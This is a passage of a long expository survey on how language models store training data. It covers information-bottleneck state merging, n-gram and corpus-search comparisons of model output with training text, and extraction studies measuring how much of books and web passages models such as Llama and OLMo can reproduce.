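For the table of three-digit histories of the Golden Mean Process, this margin is λ × (2.25 − 0.92), or 0.013 bits at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0 the margin is zero, so the table is as good a solution as the causal states. A language model's training loss likewise does not penalize memory, so a low loss is not evidence that the model has merged histories that predict the same future.

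Limited data are a separate reason to prefer few states. Patterns that arise by chance in a short sample look like predictive information, and a model with more states can pick up more of them. Still and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a penalty for each state, about 0.023 bits for samples of 100 digits with histories three digits long and futures two digits long. With this correction, their method chose two states for the Golden Mean Process and three for the Even Process, which are the right numbers for histories of that length. The Even Process needs a third state for the history 111, which doesn't show whether the current block is odd or even.

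Such short histories miss most of the Even Process's predictive information. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, calculate that three-digit histories and two-digit futures capture only 27% of it. To capture 90%, both have to be about eight digits long. The process has two main states but can produce 88 different eight-digit histories.

How much a memory limit costs depends on the process. In one that repeats 0011 forever, every bit of memory saved is a bit of prediction lost. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, give a much more forgiving example, a process with infinitely many causal states. Using histories of five digits and futures of two, they find six states and then look for the best smaller models:

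| States | Stored information | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 bits | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 bits | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 bits | 9% |
| 1 | 0 bits | 100% |

A three-state model of this process would predict almost perfectly, and its average loss would hardly reveal that it had merged anything.

### Three contexts and room for two

An invented example shows which distinctions a model with too few states loses. The next token follows one of three contexts: A in 50% of cases, B in 45% and C in 5%. It is a 1 with probability 0.9 after A, 0.1 after B and 0.3 after C. These predictions differ, so a perfect predictor needs three states, but the model has room for only two.

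Merging two contexts replaces their predictions with a weighted average r. The loss in predictive information is

cost = (p₁ + p₂) h(r) − p₁ h(r₁) − p₂ h(r₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of the contexts, r₁ and r₂ are their probabilities of a 1, and h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the uncertainty about the next token. As *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for f-Divergences* (2019) explains, this is a weighted form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

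For B and C, the average is (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3) / 0.50 = 0.12, and the cost is 0.2647 − 0.2110 − 0.0441 = 0.0096 bits per token. The three possible mergers compare as follows:

| Merger | Probability of a 1 in the merged state | Cost per token | Predictive information left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with C | 0.12 | 0.010 bits | 0.501 bits |
| A with C | 0.85 | 0.063 bits | 0.447 bits |
| A with B | 0.52 | 0.50 bits | 0.007 bits |

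Merging B with C is by far the best choice. The prediction after B moves only from 0.1 to 0.12, which adds 0.003 bits of loss each time B occurs. The prediction after C drops from 0.3 to 0.12, which adds 0.165 bits each time C occurs. C makes up a tenth of the merged state but accounts for 86% of the added loss. The larger error after C barely raises the average loss because C is so rare.

We can also choose the number of states by requiring each extra bit of memory to improve prediction by at least λ bits. Keeping A, B and C separate takes 1.234 bits of memory, while merging B and C takes exactly 1 bit. Keeping C separate therefore uses 0.234 more bits of memory and improves prediction by 0.0096 bits. If each context has to go to a single state, keeping C separate is worthwhile only when λ is below about 0.041. Two states are best from there up to a λ of about 0.50, and above that it is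 better to store nothing and always make the same prediction.

A model with room for only two states would still merge B and C after a trillion tokens, but the Alergia test, with these frequencies, would need about 1,640 tokens to tell them apart and would keep them separate after that.

### What follows from a limit

If a model has fewer states than the process has causal states, at least one of its states must mix histories with different futures, and the model loses some predictive information. If it is short by just one state, the best it can do is merge the two causal states whose merger loses the least. Marzen and Crutchfield's 2014 paper also proves that compressing the causal states is as good as compressing the full histories. An ideal model under a memory limit can therefore merge all histories that share a causal state, without losing predictive information, before it has to make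 any mergers that lose some.

Merging contexts raises the average loss more when the contexts are common and their predictions differ widely, so a model tends to merge rare contexts first. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is an extreme case. Storing it saves about 8.5 bits once, which is almost nothing when averaged over trillions of tokens.

The merged states may not be the true ones. B and C have different futures, so the state that joins them corresponds to no causal state of the process. Merging can even erase a large difference while keeping a smaller one. Suppose that two contexts each make up 49.5% of cases and give a 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, while a third makes up 1% and gives a 1 with probability 0.99. Merging the two common contexts would increase the prediction loss by 0.029 bits per token. Merging the rare context with the 0.6 context would increase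 it by only 0.007, so the merge with the smaller loss erases the near-certain prediction and keeps the two common contexts separate.

Choosing the merger that loses the least information at each step doesn't always give the best overall result either. *Objective Classification of Galaxy Spectra using the Information Bottleneck Method* uses this procedure, a sensible shortcut, to sort galaxies into classes. But suppose four equally common contexts give a 1 with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the model has room for two states. The first step merges 0.4 with 0.6, and after the second the total loss is 0.062 bits. Merging 0.2 with 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.8 would have lost only 0.035 bits.

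The theory also does not show that gradient descent, which trains language models through many small adjustments to their weights, finds the best mergers. Even a solver designed to find them can miss them. Marzen and Crutchfield used such a solver on small processes whose probabilities they knew exactly. They started it from 500 random points for each value of λ, or 5,000 when the results looked inconsistent, but they still warn that some of the solutions may not be the best possible.

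Language model training is further from the ideal, because the model can look back at earlier tokens instead of compressing them into a state. The weights still limit how many separate predictions a model can hold, and researchers have measured such storage limits in transformers, the standard type of language model. This limit seems likely to create some pressure to merge histories, but only experiments can show whether a network responds to it. Van Rossem and Saxe observed internal states merging in the small network that learned the odd-or-even task.

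## Corpus comparison: how far short word sequences explain a model's output

A predictor with limited memory has to treat some different histories as the same, and the crudest way to do so is to ignore everything except the last few words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the last n − 1 tokens in a corpus. Researchers use these counts to find out how much of a language model's behavior short sequences can explain.

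### How an n-gram model predicts

Suppose that in a small invented corpus only three words ever follow "cat":

| Words just before | slept | ran | sat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old cat | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| old cat | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| cat | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

After "the old cat", a 4-gram model gives "slept" a probability of 3/4, "ran" 1/4 and "sat" zero. If the text has "my old cat" instead, and that sequence never occurs in the corpus, the model backs off, meaning it drops the earliest word and uses the row for "old cat", where "slept" has a probability of 1/2. After "purple cat", it would back off to "cat" alone, and "ran" would become the most likely next word.

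Backing off gives an answer for contexts the corpus lacks, which a table of full contexts can't do. It treats histories as equivalent when they end in the same words, whether or not the same continuations are equally likely after each. In the Golden Mean Process from the previous section, the last digit determines the causal state, so a 2-gram model predicts as well as possible. But in the Even Process, no fixed number of digits is always enough. As with Izzo's table of counts, agreement between a language model and n-gram counts may therefore reflect either storage or a learned process.

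We can compare a model with its corpus by testing whether n-gram counts reproduce the model's predictions, or by searching its output for n-grams that the corpus doesn't contain. These two tests can give very different impressions of the same model. For example, text sampled from a 2-gram model follows the counts at every step and never contains a new pair of words, but in any rich language most of its ten-word sequences would be new.

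### Matching predictions with n-gram rules

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and then tried to match its predictions with rules based on up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training text, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". Seven tokens allow 378 distinct rules.

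For each token in 100 held-out stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's and checked whether both had the same top prediction. They did for 79% of tokens. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. Smaller sets of rules did worse:

| Rules allowed, using up to seven tokens | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard, best rule for each token | 78.9% | 67.7% |
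| Keep or drop, best rule for each token | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Latest tokens only, best length for each token | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Backing off from the longest run in the corpus | 56.7% | 43.9% |

In the first three rows, the choice of rule depends on the model's own prediction, and with hundreds of candidates, some will match by luck. Nguyen gives the extreme example of a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word. One of those rules would match the model's prediction 100% of the time, but the match would be uninformative. To guard against this, Nguyen also measured the distance between the rule's full set of probabilities and the model's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so luck can't account for all of the agreement.

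Still, a real predictor has to choose its rule without using the answer, and only the last row meets that condition. The 79% is therefore an upper estimate, and a better procedure for choosing among the same rules would probably score between 57% and 79%. Choosing the rule may be the hard part, because you can't tell from the counts alone that "tired" is irrelevant to one prediction and essential to another. Nguyen explicitly calls the rules descriptions of the model's predictions, not explanations. Some of the agreement is also to be expected, because the model's top prediction was the actual next token about 70% of the time, and two predictors that are both often right will often agree.

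The rules are perhaps more informative about how a model changes during training. At first, Nguyen's model grew closer to rules with short contexts. It later moved away from rules that use up to four tokens of context but kept getting closer to those that use six or seven. Nguyen also trained a larger model on the stories ten times over, until it overfitted. Its predictions then got worse when it was given only the last few tokens, even on the training stories. Nguyen interprets this as the model using its capacity to memorize whole contexts and losing the short-range statistics that help with new text.

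Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same shift from short to long contexts in transformers and in two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. They tested 1,418 model copies saved at different points in training, using words from sentences that were in none of the training sets. In all three designs, the models' probabilities first followed the frequency of single words, then of 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams.

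The team also tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. These measures explained the most variance early in training, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, when the models had learned little except which words are common. The share explained then fell, though never below half. It fell most in the largest Pythia models, which by then were also scoring higher than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Half the variance is a lot for such crude measures to explain, but it doesn't show that the models work by counting. Common words are more likely to come next, so any good predictor's probabilities will correlate with frequency.

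### Novelty compared with human text

Short word sequences recur by chance in any large corpus, and people also reuse phrases. A count of new n-grams in a model's output therefore means little without the same count for human text.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, made this comparison with a set of analyses called RAVEN. They gave GPT-2 and three smaller models the openings of unseen documents and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. The three smaller models were trained on Wikipedia, and 2–3% of the word pairs they produced were absent from their training text, against 6% of those in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. Sequences longer than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text, although GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of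 over 1,000 words. Model size had no clear effect on novelty.

McCoy and colleagues also looked at grammar, and found that 74% of Transformer-XL's sentences had a syntactic structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 formed new words such as "IKEA-ness". A model that only pasted together long stored passages would not do this. However, the analysis was about form, and the novel text fairly often contradicted itself.

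Three years later, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens, for text generated by Pythia models. Their first baseline for human writing was documents held out from the Pile, but a quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training portion, which made human writing look far less original than it is. They therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

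Compared with that baseline, the result was the reverse of RAVEN's. In text from the largest Pythia model, 8% of token pairs were new, compared with 5% in the human text. For 10-token runs, 93% of the model's were new, compared with 98% of those in the human text. Text from larger models was less novel. At each token, the team measured the longest run ending there that also occurred in the Pile. The average length rose from 4.2 tokens in the smallest model to 6.2 in the largest, and was 4.7 in human text. Much of the copied text was software licenses and standard code.

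The two sets of results come from different models and baselines, and GPT-2's training set was about 3% of the size of the Pile. The way a program picks words from a model's probabilities affects novelty at least as much as the model does. When Merrill and colleagues always took the most likely next token, the share of new 10-token sequences dropped from 93% to 69%. The model's weights hadn't changed, so n-gram novelty can't directly measure what the weights hold.

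### Searches of full corpora

Newer tools can search everything a model trained on. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) match answers from the open OLMo models against 4.6 trillion training tokens. Their index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a single lookup can find the longest match starting at any point in an answer. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes under five seconds. They warn that a matching document may not have caused the output.

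*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) applied the same kind of search to three open models, one with a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. The models were prompted with ordinary sentences, after any that occurred in the training data had been removed. The longest match in each output averaged 13–18 tokens. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, as in the extraction tests that the next section covers, the longest match averaged 25–32 tokens. In three of four comparisons, the models copied about as much with no prompt, or just one common word, as they did in the extraction tests. Most of this text was again licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus.

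A match of 13–18 tokens does not by itself show copying, because sentences written by people also often appear word for word in a corpus this large. Barmina and colleagues took their everyday prompts from a collection of sentences written by volunteers. Of 2,000 English sentences, 826 occurred word for word in the largest corpus, and 358 in a corpus less than a tenth of that size. Some of these matches may be copies of the collection itself. Even so, a sentence that counts as new when checked against one training set can easily turn up in a larger one.

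Exact search can also miss copied code after a trivial edit, such as renaming the variables, because every new name breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on seven-token windows of code with renamed variables, but was far worse at finding the true source than a method based on overlapping fingerprints once the windows were longer than 15 tokens.

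*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares passages by meaning instead of by shared word sequences. It finds the passage closest to a model's output in the full training data of the SmolLM models, then compares the similarity score with the typical score for new human text. When the original SmolLM models continued a human document, their text was about as close to the training data as human writing was. In the later SmolLM2 family, larger models wrote less novel text than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions wrote more novel text than those that weren't.

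Similarity of meaning is also ambiguous, because correct answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one SmolLM2 model answered that it isn't harmful, and this answer scored as very close to the training data. The instruction-trained version answered that gum could cause a blockage, and that answer scored as novel. The reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system, so the less novel answer was arguably the better one.

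### Which tasks follow the counts

A quiz answer and a translation probably depend on the training data in different ways, but novelty scores treat all text alike. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compares tasks by counting pairs of related phrases, one from the question and one from the answer, that occur in the same document. For example, if 1,000 documents contain "capital of Australia" and 600 of those also contain "Canberra", the estimated probability of "Canberra" is 0.6. The phrases can be far apart, so this method picks up associations that ordinary n-grams miss.

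The team then checked whether Pythia models gave higher probabilities to answers with higher estimates. The models did so for trivia questions, with a rank correlation above 0.35 for three-token phrases, and the correlation was stronger in larger models. It was weaker for a broad exam of school and professional subjects, and the team found no significant correlation for translation or grade-school math. An analysis of how training documents changed the models' losses gave a similar ranking of tasks, with the largest influence on trivia and the smallest on translation.

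The trivia result fits the earlier point that a model has to store facts like birthdays. The math result is much weaker evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so we can't learn much from the missing correlation about how a model that can do arithmetic does it. In translation, the models improved as the number of relevant phrase pairs rose, even though their probabilities didn't follow the counts. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned a transferable skill from the examples. That seems plausible, but the counts may also be a poor measure of what matters in translation.

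The same experiments appear to conflict with Rusty-DAWG on model size. In translation, larger Pythia models produced more phrase pairs that no document in the Pile contained. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Merrill's team used prompts similar to the training data, which encourage copying. Merrill's team compared model sizes without any prompt, but unprompted text also tends to follow the training distribution, so the explanation may still be roughly right. The two teams also used different measures, with Wang's counting pairs of separate phrases and Merrill's counting unbroken runs of words.

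In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The share of unseen n-grams differed by only about 3% in stories and in practical puzzles, while the larger model's quality scores were 19% and 39% higher, respectively. Whether bigger models copy more probably depends on the task, the prompt and what the researchers count.

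The location of matches within an answer might be more informative than their number. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching tokens in its intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. However, a decision takes up very few words, so it would contain few matches in any case.

### New strings and familiar answers

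A new string can be a trivial splice of training text. Suppose the training set contains "Anna fed the cat at noon" and "Ben fed the dog at noon", and a model writes "Anna fed the dog at noon". The sentence and its opening, "Anna fed the dog", are both new. But every pair of neighboring words occurs in the training set, so a 2-gram model could have written the sentence without any knowledge of dogs or feeding.

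A new word sequence can also be a bad one. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had professional writers rate expressions from human and AI-written fiction. About 91% of the ratings for the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty did not count the expression as creative, meaning both original and sensible in context. In the OLMo models' text, more novel expressions were less likely to make sense in context, but human text showed no such effect. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "knowing that he wouldn't", which worked because of the story around it.

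A string that appears in the training data can still be the result of a computation. OLMoTrace found one step of a model's correct answer to a competition math problem word for word in the model's training data. The step calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. As with the digits of 2^100 in the first section, the match doesn't show whether the model recalled the line or worked it out. The absence of an exact match also doesn't prove that a model stored nothing relevant. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted exact copies of passages from the training data, and models trained on the remaining data still completed those passages.

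Correct answers are more telling when they are hard to reach by splicing and no earlier text could have contained them. New mathematics comes close to meeting both conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* discussed the result that month. The problem had been open, so the model had no finished disproof to recall. The proof also passed verification in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and a random recombination of mathematical phrases would almost never pass.

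Such a case would rule out recall of the whole proof, but not of its parts. A new proof can use mostly old techniques, as many human proofs do. A search for matching strings can't show how much of the argument is new, so mathematicians would have to compare it with earlier arguments.

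## Extraction: recovering training text from trained models

Extraction tests whether a model will continue a training document word for word. It starts from the training text, unlike a corpus search, which starts from a model's output and looks for a source. Most studies of memorization in language models rely on extraction, and lawyers now cite the results in copyright cases.

### The standard test

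The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training document, called the prefix. The model then writes 50 more tokens, choosing the most likely one at every step. If these match the passage's last 50 tokens, called the suffix, the passage counts as extracted. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. Always choosing the most likely token, known as greedy decoding, makes the test repeatable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* that researchers tend to accept 50 tokens as the shortest output that is valid evidence.

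*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early results. An earlier attack on GPT-2, which did not prompt the model with its training documents, had found only 600 memorized passages. Carlini's team prompted the GPT-Neo models (125 million to 6 billion parameters) with text from their training set, the Pile, and found that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

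Larger models, more copies of the passage in the training set, and longer prompts each made extraction more likely. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extracted passages by about 19 percentage points. For the largest model, the share was 33% with prompts of 50 tokens and 65% with prompts of 450. These shares are so high because the researchers oversampled text with many copies.

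Carlini and colleagues also checked whether larger models were simply better at predicting text. They gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. The passages that GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. This is good evidence that most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memory.

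### The probability of an exact continuation

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has memorized well. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. The correct token was the most probable one for each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding took a different token and never returned to the original text. When the model sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, it produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

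Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of the exact suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The tester can compute the suffix's probability without sampling, by feeding the model all 100 tokens at once and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the suffix tokens. In the studies described here, the model may choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the tester first rescales those 40 probabilities to add up to one.

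The product shrinks quickly. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the probability of all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In the terms of the first section, each token costs 0.15 bits and the suffix costs 7.6 bits. To see the suffix at least once with 95% probability, a user needs n attempts, where

n ≥ log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − p)

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
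|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |

A common cutoff for probabilistic extraction is a probability of 0.1%. To reach it on a 50-token suffix, a model has to give each token a probability of about 0.87 on average, which models rarely do unless they were trained on the text.

### Near-verbatim copies

Requiring an exact match is also strict. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation from a Llama 1 model differs from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a period, but the standard test counts it as a failure. The model produces that version with a probability of 14.8%, the exact text with 14.3%, and a third version, two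 small edits away, with 6.7%, so the probability of getting the sentence in some nearly exact form is at least 35.8%.

Near-verbatim extraction adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a set number of edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token suffix in at most two places, which is far too many to check individually. Estimating the total probability by sampling can take around 100,000 attempts per passage.

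Cooper and colleagues use beam search, which takes less computation. It builds many continuations in parallel and keeps only the 20 most probable after each token. The tester then adds up the probabilities of the continuations close enough to the original. The sum can be too low, since the search may have dropped some close copies, but never too high. On Wikipedia text, this method raised the share of passages extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages in the study, the probability was zero for the exact text but more than 85% for a near-exact copy.

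### Two hundred books

Average extraction rates are a poor guide to how much of any particular document a model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models to measure how much of each of 200 books they had memorized. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The team chose 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

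The tests covered each book from beginning to end, with a new 100-token passage starting every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. The team calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters in at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen cutoff.

Most models had memorized almost nothing of most books, but there were exceptions. At the 0.1% cutoff, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorized essentially all of *1984*. The next table uses stricter cutoffs and compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had trained on both books.

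| Model | *Harry Potter*, suffix probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 4% and 6% for models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Newer Llama models had usually memorized more than older ones of about the same size. Popular books tended to have higher coverage, probably partly because of copies elsewhere on the web. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear on many websites.

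Every test begins with 50 correct tokens, so high coverage doesn't necessarily mean that a model can recite a book without help. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using beam search. It generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The program intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The team calls this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

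*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction also works on commercial models, but only for some books and some models.

To check whether text could pass the 0.1% cutoff by chance, the team ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models' training had ended. In one 2025 novel, no suffix outside the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵ when the prompts were 50 tokens long. The cutoff is a trillion times higher, so chance seems very unlikely to explain the results for *Harry Potter*.

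### Text that a model can produce without a verbatim copy

Two papers from 2025 nevertheless question whether producing a text proves that a model memorized it. Morris and colleagues point out that the right prompt can make a model output almost any string. Limiting the prompt to the text's opening doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may also complete a text by generalizing. For instance, a model that can add can complete a sum it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer a definition of memorization based on bits.

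The other challenge comes from the experiment in the first section, where Liu and colleagues found that retrained models could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. The team checked a random sample of these passages and found near-copies of every one in the original training data. The stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, reduced the share to about 1%. The passages that models could still complete after this filtering were more often predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the exact filter on another model. Many of the passages this model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate, which often exist in many slightly different versions.

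Liu and colleagues also taught models to complete a text without showing them an intact copy. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a tweet and part of a newspaper article, and created as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on copies of the tweet with half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word. Fine-tuning on 25-token chunks of a text, surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed to teach models to complete it.

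The models still learned the tweet from their training data. They pieced it together from the damaged copies, which together contained the whole tweet. The experiment shows that a search for exact matches can't prove that a text was absent from training, which is also the main conclusion Liu and colleagues draw.

### A calibrated comparison

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply to both papers. They agree that reproducing a training text is not enough to prove memorization, but argue that it becomes good evidence if the model gives the text a much higher probability than it gives to similar text from outside the training set. They call this a matched comparison.

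When given a passage in the prompt and asked to repeat it, OLMo 2 32B Instruct exactly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from later Wikipedia entries. The rates are nearly equal, so success on this task is not evidence of memorization.

The same problem affects a more serious method, which searches for a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the model output a target text. It counts the target as memorized if the string is shorter. With a slightly modified version, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

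Their calibrated test turns the comparison into a decision rule:

1. Choose the model, the prompts, the way the model picks tokens and the score, such as the probability of the exact suffix. Keep all of these fixed.
2. Collect control passages that resemble the passages under test but were not in the training data. For Wikipedia, these can come from entries written after training ended.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.
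4. Score the controls and rank them. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the fifth-highest score becomes the threshold.
5. Score each passage under test, and call it memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

The reasoning behind the threshold requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If a passage was not in the training data and came from the same source as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in a combined ranking. It exceeds the fifth-highest control only if it lands in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001, or about 0.1%.

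Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after training had ended. All prompts were 50 tokens long, and the suffixes were either 10 or 50 tokens:

| Measure | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced with greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
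| Suffix probability needed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token suffixes, the match rate for unseen text is about a quarter of the rate for training passages, so testing only training text would considerably overstate memorization. Longer suffixes produce fewer exact matches but much better evidence, because unseen text so rarely gets a high probability over 50 tokens that even a suffix with a probability of one in 100,000 stands out.

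Clean controls are hard to find because new Wikipedia entries often reuse old text. Twelve of the 5,000 controls for the 50-token test contained text from the training data. Under the strictest setting, where a passage must beat every control, removing those twelve raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contaminated controls make the test undercount memorized passages, and controls that are harder to predict than the passages under test make it overcount them.

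### How much the reply settles

Cooper and colleagues object that neither Liu's team nor Morris's removed near-copies of training data from the text they treated as unseen. If a near-copy was in the training set, completing the passage may well be memorization. This convincingly explains most of the 40%, and Liu's search for near-copies supports it. Percy Liang is an author of both Cooper's and Liu's papers, and the two teams seem to disagree more about what to call these cases than about what happened in them.

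The objection applies less to the strict filter, which would have removed most near-copies. The patterns that passed this filter also show a limit of the calibrated test. A model will give a list of Roman numerals a very high probability whether or not it memorized that list. If fewer than five of the 5,000 controls are lists of this kind, the threshold stays low, and the test will classify every such list in the training data as memorized. The 0.1% error rate is an average over all passages from the source, so the rate for one type of passage can be much higher. Morris's example of a sum raises the same problem. A tester could solve it by comparing sums with unseen sums and lists with unseen lists, but would have to know in advance which kinds of text are predictable.

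### Memorized but practically impossible to extract

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired four titles from Books3 with books that the same authors published after Llama 3.1's training had ended. One pair was *The Hunger Games* and *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They removed quotations of older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", from the new books. They set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining 50-token suffix in the new book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

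These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A suffix reaches 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.38, so the thresholds are less extreme than they look. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and a little over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%). For Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the share was 31.3%. Only one passage in the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold.

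Much of this text is too improbable to recover by sampling from the model. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% probability. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and a user could produce it in a realistic number of attempts.

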